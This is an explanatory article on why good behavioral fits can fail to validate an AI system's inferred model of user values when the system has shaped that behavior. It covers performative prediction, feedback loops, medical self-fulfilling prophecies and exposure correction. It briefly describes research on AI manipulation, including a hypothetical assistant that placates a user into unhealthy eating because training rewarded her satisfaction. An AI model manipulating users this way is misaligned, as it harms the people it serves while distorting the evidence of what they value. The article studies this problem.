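# Validating an AI system's model of what people value when the system has shaped their behavior

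## The check, and the ways a system gets into its own evidence

Many AI systems act on an estimate of what people want. A film service uses one to order its catalogue, and a navigation app uses one to pick a road. The estimate is often an *inferred reward*, a numerical model of what a person values that a program works out from the person's behavior or feedback. One much-studied method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behavior. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, higher where the agent values the result more.

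Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this method alongside its older counterpart in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters inferred from 110 million trips, without asking travelers, how they weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on those weights improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

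A single choice between two options, *a* and *b*, is enough to show how behavior turns into numbers. The usual model, which goes by the names softmax and logit, gives the probability of choosing *a* as

P(a) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the reward. It follows that ln[P(a)/P(b)] = r(a) − r(b). If someone picks *a* three times out of four, the inferred reward of *a* lies ln 3, or about 1.1, above that of *b*. The calculation assumes that people choose an option more often because they value it more. When choices also have later consequences, many reward functions fit the same behavior, as Rawat and Rust explain, and even a perfect fit can go with wrong rewards.

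A validator cannot compare these numbers with the person's true values, because nobody can observe those values. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) treats value as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can only infer from visible signs, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. Clicks and viewing time are such signs, but according to the paper, many critics find them a poor stand-in for value. Validators therefore use *behavioral validation*, which tests an inferred reward by how well it predicts what people choose or approve. They set aside part of the data, estimate the reward from the rest, and check how well it predicts the choices in the part they set aside. This kind of test is fair for a weather forecast because the forecast does not alter the weather.

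### The feedback loop

A deployed recommender changes what it predicts. In a *feedback loop*, a system affects behavior, the behavior becomes data, and the data train or test the system. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, split the loop at the moment of consumption. Before consumption, the system predicts what a user will like and makes suggestions, which its designers intend to influence the choice. Afterward, the user gives a rating, which designers treat as "ground truth" because they assume the suggestion didn't affect it.

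The feedback loop affects testing as well as training. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by what a system's decisions affect: who turns up, what those people are like, what the operator measures about them, how things turn out for them, or which cases enter the data set. Lending has the last kind of loop, because a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same classification and notes that past decisions can bias an evaluation when they have influenced its sample. For recommenders, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, observe that such data favor candidates similar to the system that was running when the data were collected.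 A new system that would suit people better can score worse simply because it recommends things they never had the chance to pick.

There is some field evidence of such a loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) follows people's feeds after a campaign on a platform with a recommender. The campaign raised the share of celebrity content in recommendations by 1.13 and 1.71 percent, in relative terms, for two groups of users with moderate earlier exposure. The share hardly changed where the platform already served a lot of it. Judging from this pattern, the recommender appears to have used people's responses to adjust what it showed them next. The effects are small, but the changes run across 38 content categories in a way that habit alone would not predict.

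Personalized assistants can have the same problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that they treat a user's currently inferred preferences as a fixed target, even though using the assistant may help change those preferences.

### Five routes into the evidence

The plainest route is *exposure*: which options a person saw, how often and in what position. On Netflix, recommendations account for about 80 percent of viewing hours. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report an experiment there on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. In the second group, viewing moved away from the most popular titles toward moderately popular ones. The accompanying model has person *i*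 choose the title *j* with the highest value of

V(i, j) = U(i, j) + b · 1[j is on the recommended list],

provided that it beats watching nothing. Here U is the person's true utility, the bracket equals 1 for a title on the list and 0 otherwise, and b is a positive bonus that stands for the trouble of searching which a recommendation saves. A validator who reads plays as a direct record of U will count the bonus as taste. Within the model U never moves, so exposure alters behavior alone.

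Viewing data still carry information about taste. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), also a Netflix study, attributes most of the extra viewing that recommendations produce to good targeting and less to exposure alone, so people often play a recommended film because it suits them. The estimate comes from observational data and is valid only if differences in what Netflix showed people were as good as random after accounting for known characteristics of the user, title and situation.

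Two people with the same options can choose differently because of *choice architecture*, meaning the ordering, framing and default settings of those options. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite organ-donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because departing from a default takes effort. Few people would take that increase as evidence that the population had become more generous. Rank also affects choices. In a simulation, Chaney and colleagues multiply each item's appeal by its rank to the power −0.8, a curve that approximates observed click rates. An item in tenth place then needs more than six times the appeal of the top item to be clicked instead. The simulated users' behavior grows more alike even though their underlying preferences stay fixed.

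A system can alter a person by changing their *beliefs*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries because training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing raises her satisfaction more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. If what changed was her belief about the risks, she may want good health as much as ever while choosing against it. Persuasion of some kind also occurs with real users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomized trial that four weeks of conversation with a chatbot shifted what people believed about AI consciousness.

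The trial also bears on changed *preferences*, the route by which a person comes to want different things. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes every weekday with a chatbot that researchers had tuned, to varying degrees, to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder about ending the conversations, and their sadness rose more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. People wanted more AI companionship even as its appeal faded, and an analyst who counted return visits could have recorded this as rising value. The sadness result should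 be read with some caution because the increase came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

People's preferences also change without any system's influence. A *preference shift* is a change in a person's preferences from one time to another, whatever the cause. To isolate a recommender's effect, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares the shift with how preferences would have changed without the recommender. The *no-system baseline* is how a person's preferences and behavior would have developed without the system.

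The remaining way a system can affect its own evidence is through *ratings and reports*. Adomavicius and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers showed people a predicted rating, secretly moved up or down, before asking for their own. Moving the prediction by one star moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale. This held for films, television shows, songs and jokes, and also when people had just finished watching. Suppose someone would give a film three stars without seeing a prediction, and the system shows them a prediction of four. At that rate, the person answers 3.35, and the system's measured error falls from 1 to 0.65 although its prediction is no better.

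Researchers have not settled whether a displayed rating changes the person or only what the person reports. The rating may only anchor the answer, but one proposed explanation is that it changes the experience itself, and in a further experiment an added star raised what people would pay for a song by almost 20 percent. Lists of recommendations without displayed ratings produced no discernible bias, so the effect seems to depend largely on showing the number. Surveys outside the product are not entirely free of this problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of findings that people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the same options.

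It is hard to tell from a log whether a system has changed a person or only their behavior. The time someone spends on an item depends on what the recommender showed them, as Pagan and colleagues note, whether or not their interests have changed. A news recommender can also shift its readers' opinions. In both cases, the log shows more minutes spent on the recommended kind of article. Exposure may also change what people like, since months of seeing little but one kind of article can give them a taste for it.

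### Influence and manipulation

Changing someone does not by itself count against a system. Kanwal and Tran point to education and public health, which shape preferences deliberately and with good reason. Schools cultivate fairness and self-control, and health programs work against the wish to smoke. Recommendations can do good in a similar way, because people often learn what they like by trying it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who infers her own tastes from what she has consumed. Varied exposure teaches her a lot, but more of the same gives her redundant information, and she may never learn what she likes. Whoever designs the exposure can use it to help her discover her tastes or to manipulate her beliefs about them.

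Researchers disagree about where influence becomes manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues find no consensus definition and set out four considerations that different definitions combine: whether training rewards the influence (incentive), whether the system pursues it as if by plan (intent), whether the person is unaware of it (covertness), and whether it leaves the person worse off (harm).

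None of the four is easy to apply. Guilt trips can work even when the target sees them happening, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives this as a reason not to tie manipulation too closely to secrecy. Harm has to be judged against a baseline, and if every departure from a person's starting point counted as harm, a news recommender that kept its readers informed would be harming them. A formal description of the change may not settle whether the influence is desirable. In the 2024 paper that includes the Alice example, Carroll and colleagues also describe a system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants conspiracy content. They keep the mathematics but change the story, and under some of the new stories the same influence looks desirable.

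A validator has to judge separately whether a system's influence was good and whether the resulting behavior is good evidence of what people valued before it. Suppose a chess teacher predicts that a pupil will love the game, teaches her well for a year, and then cites her devotion as proof that he read her tastes correctly at the start. Even if the lessons did her nothing but good, her devotion is poor evidence of what she wanted before them. Likewise, behavior shaped by a recommender is poor evidence of what its users wanted beforehand, even if they all welcome its influence.

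### A constructed example: reports and clips

The following example and its figures are invented. An app offers long reports and short clips. Its users fall into three groups that started out alike and differ only in the recommender they have had. The last column shows the result of applying the two-option formula to each group's choices.

| Recommender | Share of choices that are clips | Inferred reward of a clip minus that of a report |
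|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 |
| Clip-heavy, after some months | 90% | +2.20 |
| Report-heavy, after some months | 30% | −0.85 |

The first row is the no-system baseline. A company that runs the clip-heavy version would infer that its users strongly prefer clips, predict that they will choose clips nine times in ten, and find that share in the next week's logs. With the report-heavy version, it would infer the opposite and find that confirmed too. It is impossible to tell from the shares alone which route produced the gap. The clip-heavy feed may have rarely offered reports, or its users may have lost the patience for long reading.

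A validator judging the company's model first asks whether it could fit this well no matter what people value. The validator then separates what users chose from what the feed showed them, and finds out whether the users themselves have changed. The next step is to check whether training rewards the system for changing people and, if the product is a chat assistant, how far its user ratings can be trusted. The validator must also decide which preferences to judge by, since those from before and after the months of use may disagree. The validator can then run experiments on people the system has not shaped, forecast how a new version would shift preferences before it is released, and stop the system from steering what it learns about people.

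## Telling when a good fit proves nothing

Suppose the clip-heavy and report-heavy feeds from the example belong to two companies, each with a model that fits its own logs exactly. The clip model predicts clips in 90 percent of choices, and the report model predicts them in 30 percent. Tested on the other company's logs, each model would be off by 60 percentage points. On people who never had a recommender, the clip model would be off by 50 points and the report model by 10.

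| Whose choices | Actual share of clips | Clip model (predicts 90%) | Report model (predicts 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the clip-heavy feed | 90% | off by 0 points; error 0.09 | off by 60 points; error 0.45 |
| Users of the report-heavy feed | 30% | off by 60 points; error 0.57 | off by 0 points; error 0.21 |
| People with no recommender | 40% | off by 50 points; error 0.49 | off by 10 points; error 0.25 |

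Each error is the average squared difference between the outcome, counted as 1 for a clip and 0 for a report, and the model's prediction. If the actual share of clips is q and the model predicts p, this average is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The q(1 − q) term remains even when the model predicts the share exactly, because single choices still vary around it.

Both companies performed a *circular validation*, which is behavioral validation on behavior the tested system helped produce. The clip model ranks clips above reports, and it passes even though people without a recommender choose reports more often. More logs from the same feed would not reveal the mistake, because everyone in them has been using that feed.

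### Stability and performative risk

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a mathematical theory of performative predictions, meaning predictions that influence their own outcomes. In one example, a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The theory centers on the *distribution map* D, which takes a deployed model's parameters θ (the numbers that determine its predictions) and returns D(θ), the distribution of data that people produce while the model is in use. In the example, D returns 90 percent clips for the clip model and 30 percent for the report model.

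Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, meaning the error that model θ makes on a data point Z, and let E stand for an average. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment would produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The symbol θ appears twice because the model makes the predictions and also helps to make the data. *Performative stability* is a weaker property. A model θ* is stable if no rival in its class predicts better on the data that θ* itself produces:

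E[ℓ(Z; θ*)] ≤ E[ℓ(Z; θ)] for every rival θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*) on both sides.

A company therefore tests rival models on data that the deployed model produced. Among models that predict one share for everybody, the clip model and the report model are both stable, which the company can establish from its own logs. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of a single model, whereas finding the lowest performative risk means comparing every possible model on the data that each would produce.

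Performative risk is the more demanding standard, but it doesn't measure values either. The clip model does better on it than the report model (0.09 versus 0.21), although it is much further from how people choose without a recommender. Its risk is lower because nearly all its users do the same thing, which makes their behavior easy to predict.

A small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how these standards pull apart. They use a biased coin, but it translates easily into clips. Let X be 1 for people who lean toward clips and −1 for people who lean away from them. The model predicts a clip with probability 1/2 + θX, and people then choose one with probability

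1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the lean people have without the system, and ε is how strongly the prediction feeds back into behavior. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, people with X = 1 choose clips 60 percent of the time without any influence, and a model with θ = 0.1 predicts exactly that. Once the model is in use, the same people choose clips 62 percent of the time, so it looks slightly wrong. If engineers retrain it to predict 62 percent, the share rises to 62.4 percent. Further retraining leads to a stable model with θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125, where the predicted and actual shares are both 62.5 percent.

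The lowest performative risk lies further out, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. This model predicts that people will choose clips 66.7 percent of the time, but they do so only 63.3 percent of the time. Overstating the lean moves behavior away from an even split, which is the hardest case to predict, and this lowers the risk by more than the prediction error raises it. Of the three models, the one that correctly describes people without the system has the highest performative risk. An engineer who retrained it to correct its apparent error would make that description wrong.

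Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, stable models also lie near the one with the lowest performative risk, but this bound can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. In a version where the model is a single number θ, the data point is z = 0.7θ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. The performative risk is then −0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.7, so it converges to zero, the worst model. If the factor were below 0.5, zero would be the best. The case is artificial, but it shows that convergence can't be treated as a sign of quality.

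### Perfect calibration without information

A validator might try to catch the clip model with a stricter test of fit, usually calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. For much of the twentieth century, it was an open question whether forecasts could be calibrated when they affect the events they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them fail. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts of such events exist, but they gave no efficient way to find them.

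*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method for making calibrated forecasts even when the forecasts influence the outcomes. The forecaster issues a prediction, observes the outcome, and chooses the next prediction so that the errors so far tend to cancel. After n rounds it has n forecasting rules, one from each round, and the finished predictor picks one at random for each forecast. Its remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method can also achieve multicalibration, a stronger property that requires calibration within many subgroups at once. The proof doesn't assume that people react smoothly, so behavior may jump when a forecast crosses some threshold. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo also proves that a predictor calibrated in this way against a class of rivals is stable against them.

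This result is discouraging for anyone validating an inferred reward. If a procedure can become calibrated no matter how behavior depends on its forecasts, its calibration is weak evidence about what people would have done without them.

How weak is clear from the construction at the end of the paper. It involves a single yes-or-no outcome and no information about individuals. Let the outcome be choosing a clip, and let p be the predicted probability. People then choose a clip with probability

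g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No fixed prediction is exactly right. If the model predicts that the probability of a clip is 0.40, the actual probability is 0.41, and if it predicts 0.70, the actual probability is 0.69. Perdomo's solution mixes two predictions. The model predicts 0.5 half the time and 0.5 + α the other half, where α is tiny. The probability of a clip is 0.51 in the first case and 0.49 + α in the second, so predictions and outcomes both average 0.5 + α/2. For any test that treats nearly identical predictions alike, the calibration error shrinks as α approaches zero.

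The calibrated predictor nevertheless explains none of the variation in what people choose, because its average squared error is about 1/4, the full variance of a fair coin toss. If a model always predicted a clip, people would choose clips 99 percent of the time and the model's error would be 0.01. A model that never predicted a clip would have the same error. The calibrated predictor has the highest performative risk of any model in the example, 25 times the lowest.

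Every prediction in this invented world is accurate to within one point, so a close fit is no evidence of how people would choose if left alone. Of the two best models, one makes nearly everyone choose clips and the other makes nearly everyone avoid them, and minimizing performative risk gives no reason to prefer either.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them. This makes sense when a prediction is meant to change the outcome, as in the American school districts Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, which predict which students may fail to graduate so that staff can help them. But steering is a problem for a validator who wants to know what people valued before the system influenced them, because their steered behavior is no longer good evidence of those values.

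The construction proves that perfect calibration *can* be uninformative. It doesn't show how often that happens, and real people presumably follow predictions less closely than the construction assumes. The theorems also cover only the case in which predictions change outcomes but not the characteristics the model uses to make them. A recommender doesn't fit that case well, because its predictions influence which clips someone watches, and those clips become inputs to its later predictions.

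### Good scores and worse outcomes in medicine

A medical example of the same problem makes the harm easy to see. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so under the new rule they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though theirs are the tumors that respond to it. The hospital now treats only patients who do not benefit. More of the untreated patients die, as the model predicted.

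The usual score for such a model is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumors, and 50 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 30 without it. When everyone is treated, 60 of the 110 survivors have slow tumors and 50 of the 90 patients who die have fast ones. For a model with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those two fractions, or 0.55. When the new rule withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumors, 60 of the 90 survivors have slow tumors and 70 of the 110 patients who die have fast ones. The AUC rises to 0.65, even though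 20 more patients have died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse than under the old policy. They work out when a change in AUC accompanies harm in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and it now treats those whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

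| What the model predicts | Who gets treatment under the new policy | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
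| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the top row. Patients with slow tumors receive the same treatment as before, so a rise in AUC can only mean that those with fast tumors are doing worse. The bottom row contains the opposite case, in which the AUC falls because the deployment succeeded. Suppose doctors start giving a cholesterol-lowering drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, and it works. These patients now have fewer heart attacks, so they are harder to tell apart from everyone else, and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a policy that was saving lives.

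In the preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) simulated a grid of effect sizes to find out whether harmful cases require extreme conditions. In one group of patients, treatment changed the odds of the outcome by a factor of at most 2.5. In the other group, that factor could be up to 2.5 times larger or smaller. Even among treatments that help on average, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Harmful cases also occurred when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The study used no patient data, so it shows that such cases can arise under ordinary conditions, but not how common they are in hospitals.

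The preprint also shows that if a model is calibrated on historical data and is still calibrated after deployment, then for each group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. Such a model is useless for deciding whom to treat. This doesn't contradict Perdomo's result, because the two concern different data. Perdomo's predictor is calibrated on the data that its own deployment produces, which is always possible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues require the same model to be calibrated on data from before deployment as well, which is possible only if deployment left the outcomes unchanged.

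That result is also useful for validating inferred rewards, where it would be good news because the validator, unlike a doctor, hopes to find that the model changed nothing. Suppose a model predicted that clips would make up 40 percent of what people watch, and this was right both for people with no recommender and for people using the model's feed. Then the feed would not have shifted the overall share. Individual changes could still cancel out in that average, so the comparison is more convincing when it also holds within groups.

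Harmful predictions can persist because they cut off the evidence that would correct them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies venovenous ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. The rule might exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology then improves enough to save some of them, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receive it. Similarly, if a feed has stopped offering reports, its data can't show whether its users would now read one.

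Circular evidence can also hide that a model is right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates prophecies that change an outcome from what it calls operative ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. A patient who dies after doctors predict death and withdraw treatment might have died anyway. Likewise, some users of the clip-heavy feed would have chosen clips without it. The prediction was correct about them, but their logs look the same as those of people the feed has changed.

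### From survival to preference

The medical results depend on two facts that have no equivalent for preferences. Doctors can observe whether a patient survived, and nearly everyone agrees that survival is the better outcome. The labels "harmful" and "beneficial" in the table depend on that agreement. When the share of clips rises from 40 to 90 percent, a validator can tell that behavior has changed, but to judge whether the change is good, the validator must decide whether to go by what people wanted before the feed or what they want now.

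Falling accuracy is harder to interpret for the same reason. It may be a good sign if a feed has introduced people to things they turn out to like, so that the old estimate of their tastes no longer fits. It may also mean that the model was poor from the start, or that people are tiring of the product. In the heart-attack case, a count of heart attacks shows whether the fall in accuracy is a good sign. A recommender has no equally neutral measure, because the system can influence clicks, viewing time and ratings.

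People's preferences also depend on what they were shown before. The original theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. That is plausible for the hospital, where earlier predictions haven't affected a new patient's tumor, but a returning feed user has already watched months of clips. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies a version in which the data may depend on every model deployed so far, and gives music platforms as an example of where this matters. In this version, a whole sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have done better on the data the sequence produced. A music service could meet that standard for years while its listeners' tastes changed with its playlists. A validator also couldn't recover the no-system baseline by switching the feed off for a day, because people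 would keep their altered habits.

### When a fit still carries information

Behavioral data can still be useful, but how much we can learn from a good fit depends on how much of the behavior the system could have caused. In the coin example, if ε is zero, the same model is stable, has the lowest performative risk and describes how people behave without the system.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this influence called the performative response rate. It is m/n, where n is the number of people in a sample and m is the number who changed what they did because of the predictions. Suppose clips make up 90 percent of choices under a clip-heavy feed, and a validator knows that the feed altered at most 5 percent of choices. The share without the feed would then be between 85 and 95 percent, so the fit is informative. In the constructed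 example, at least half of the choices must have changed, so the interval is far too wide to be useful. Measuring m is also difficult. The paper's example is a navigation app, which can count the drivers who leave their route because of a predicted traffic jam. A feed has no similar way to count the people who would have chosen to read a report a year ago but now choose a clip.

They also warn against relying on a pilot group. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfill the model's predictions while the wider population does the reverse. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error, and the bound grows as more people respond. They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in a setting where a job center uses predicted risk of long-term unemployment to assign people to training. The more people it assigns, the more it changes their prospects and the less reliably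 it can learn about the population. Companies face a similar tradeoff when they let a feed strongly influence early users and then use them as the test set.

Choices that go against the system are more informative than choices that follow it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses models that learn from deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment. It suggests giving those outcomes less weight and looking for cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite a predicted poor outcome. On the clip-heavy feed, a user scrolling past a screen of clips to open a report is better evidence of a taste for reports than a tap on the top clip is of a taste for clips, because the feed made opening the report less likely. But such users may be unusual, and a validator who counted only them would overstate how much everyone else wants to read.

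A harder test is to ask one model to predict behavior under several systems. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution map first, then using it to look for the model with the lowest performative risk. A validator needs only the first step. In the example, the model would take the type of feed as an input and have to predict 90 percent clips under one feed, 30 percent under the other and 40 percent with no feed. Neither company's model could pass, since each predicts the same share whatever the feed. A model that passed on groups it had not trained on would deserve some credit, because no single feed could have made all three predictions come true.

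## Separating what people chose from what they were shown

A feed can distort the record of people's choices without changing their preferences. This case is easier for a validator because the preferences still exist and the operator can log what the feed showed each person. Chaney and colleagues call the problem *algorithmic confounding*. It arises when a platform models behavior without accounting for its own recommendations, and so attributes their effect to users' preferences.

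### A simulation with fixed tastes

To isolate this distortion, Chaney and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated users a fixed utility for every item. Ten new items arrive at each step, and every user picks one item they haven't picked before. Four of the six recommenders rank items by popularity, by how well their attributes match the user's profile, by what the user's friends chose, or by matrix factorization, which summarizes users and items along a few hidden dimensions of taste. The other two serve as comparisons, one ranking items at random and an "ideal" one using every user's true utilities. The paper reports runs of 1,000 steps, although the two training schedules it describes each add up to 100. In one schedule, the recommenders train once, halfway through. In the other, they start training after ten steps and retrain at each of the remaining 90.

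The study measures the overlap between two users by dividing the number of items both consumed by the number that at least one of them consumed. If two people each watched 20 films and had 10 in common, their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should often like the same things. The researchers therefore paired each user with the user the recommender judged most similar, then compared the pair's overlap with what it would have been under ideal recommendations.

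After a single round of training, the overlap between users rose slightly above the ideal level and then drifted back to it. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The users who lost the most utility generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbor. A validator who looked only at average accuracy could miss these users.

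It's less clear that the feedback loop was responsible. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) rebuilt this simulated world and added a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items instead of its own recommendations. This recommender made users' recommendations *more* alike than the ordinary one did. Krauth et al. measured overlap in what the system recommended, not in what people consumed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But some of the excess overlap may come from the type of model or the amount of data it has.

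A larger simulation also had mixed results. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records and retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years. They varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. On the Amazon data, going from never to always more than doubled the average overlap between users for three of the recommenders. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15 percent.

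Individual users' consumption also became less varied over time, whichever recommender they had. This happened at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole explanation. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40 percent of the items they considered came from their own past favorites and another 40 percent from what was popular. A validator who compared people only before and after using a feed could blame the feed for narrowing that would have happened anyway.

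### Why held-out data favor a familiar system

Clicks from a feed that shows mostly clips are an unfair test of a model that ranks reports first, because the test treats reports nobody saw in much the same way as reports everybody ignored. Chaney and colleagues warn that public data sets have the same problem. The film site MovieLens, for instance, recommends films based on other users' behavior, so tests on its data probably overstate how well methods that do the same work.

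A few items can decide the result of such a test. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, explain this with a well-known medical example. In a study of kidney stones, treatment B succeeded more often than treatment A overall (83 versus 78 percent), but A did better on both small stones (93 versus 87 percent) and large ones (73 versus 69 percent). Doctors had mostly used A for large stones, which are harder to treat, and this lowered its overall success rate. This kind of reversal, where a trend changes direction when groups are combined, is called Simpson's paradox.

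In recommendation data, how often the system showed an item corresponds to stone size. Jadidinejad and colleagues split the MovieLens test data into the few films with the most ratings and all the others, and compared two common methods, Bayesian personalized ranking and weighted matrix factorization. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when films that people liked appear nearer the top.

| Test data | Personalized ranking | Matrix factorization |
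|---|---|---|
| All films, usual test | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| The 4 most heavily rated films (1% of ratings) | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| The other 3,445 films (99% of ratings) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Both groups, weighted by their share of ratings | 0.344 | 0.351 |

Personalized ranking wins the usual test because of four films. The table can't prove that matrix factorization is really better, because MovieLens has no ratings of randomly chosen films to check against.

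Two other data sets do have random ratings. Yahoo asked 5,400 music listeners to rate ten randomly selected songs each, and 290 people in a simulated coat shop each rated 16 randomly selected coats. The researchers ranked 104 models by the usual test and by their performance on the random items. Leaving ties aside, the two rankings put about 81 percent of pairs of models in the same order for Yahoo, but only 60 percent for the coats, where guessing would give 50. Splitting the data by exposure and reweighting the groups raised agreement to about 86 percent for Yahoo and 64 percent for the coats. Discarding the five most popular coats instead raised agreement for the coats to 75 percent.

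### Dividing by the chance of exposure

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects each click by dividing it by the item's propensity, which is the chance that the system would show that item.

A hypothetical feed shows one item at a time, chosen at random, with a 10 percent chance of a report and a 90 percent chance of a clip. The following invented log covers 1,000 impressions, each a single showing of one item.

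| | Impressions | Clicks | Chance of exposure | Clicks divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Clips | 900 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |

Clips received more than seven times as many raw clicks as reports. But the feed had only a one-in-ten chance of showing a report, so each click on a report counts as ten. The last column estimates how many clicks each type would have received if the feed had shown only that type in all 1,000 impressions, and the estimate is higher for reports.

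The correction also changes the inferred reward. If we put the raw clicks into the two-option formula, a clip's reward is ln(360/50), or 1.97, higher than a report's. It makes more sense to treat each impression as a choice between clicking and scrolling past. Relative to scrolling past, a report then has a reward of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and a clip has a reward of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. A clip is therefore worth 0.41 less than a report, the same difference as for the people without a recommender in the first example.

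The same method can estimate how a feed would do before anyone deploys it. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the general formula:

R = (1/n) · Σ [π(i|u) / b(u, i)] · r(u, i).

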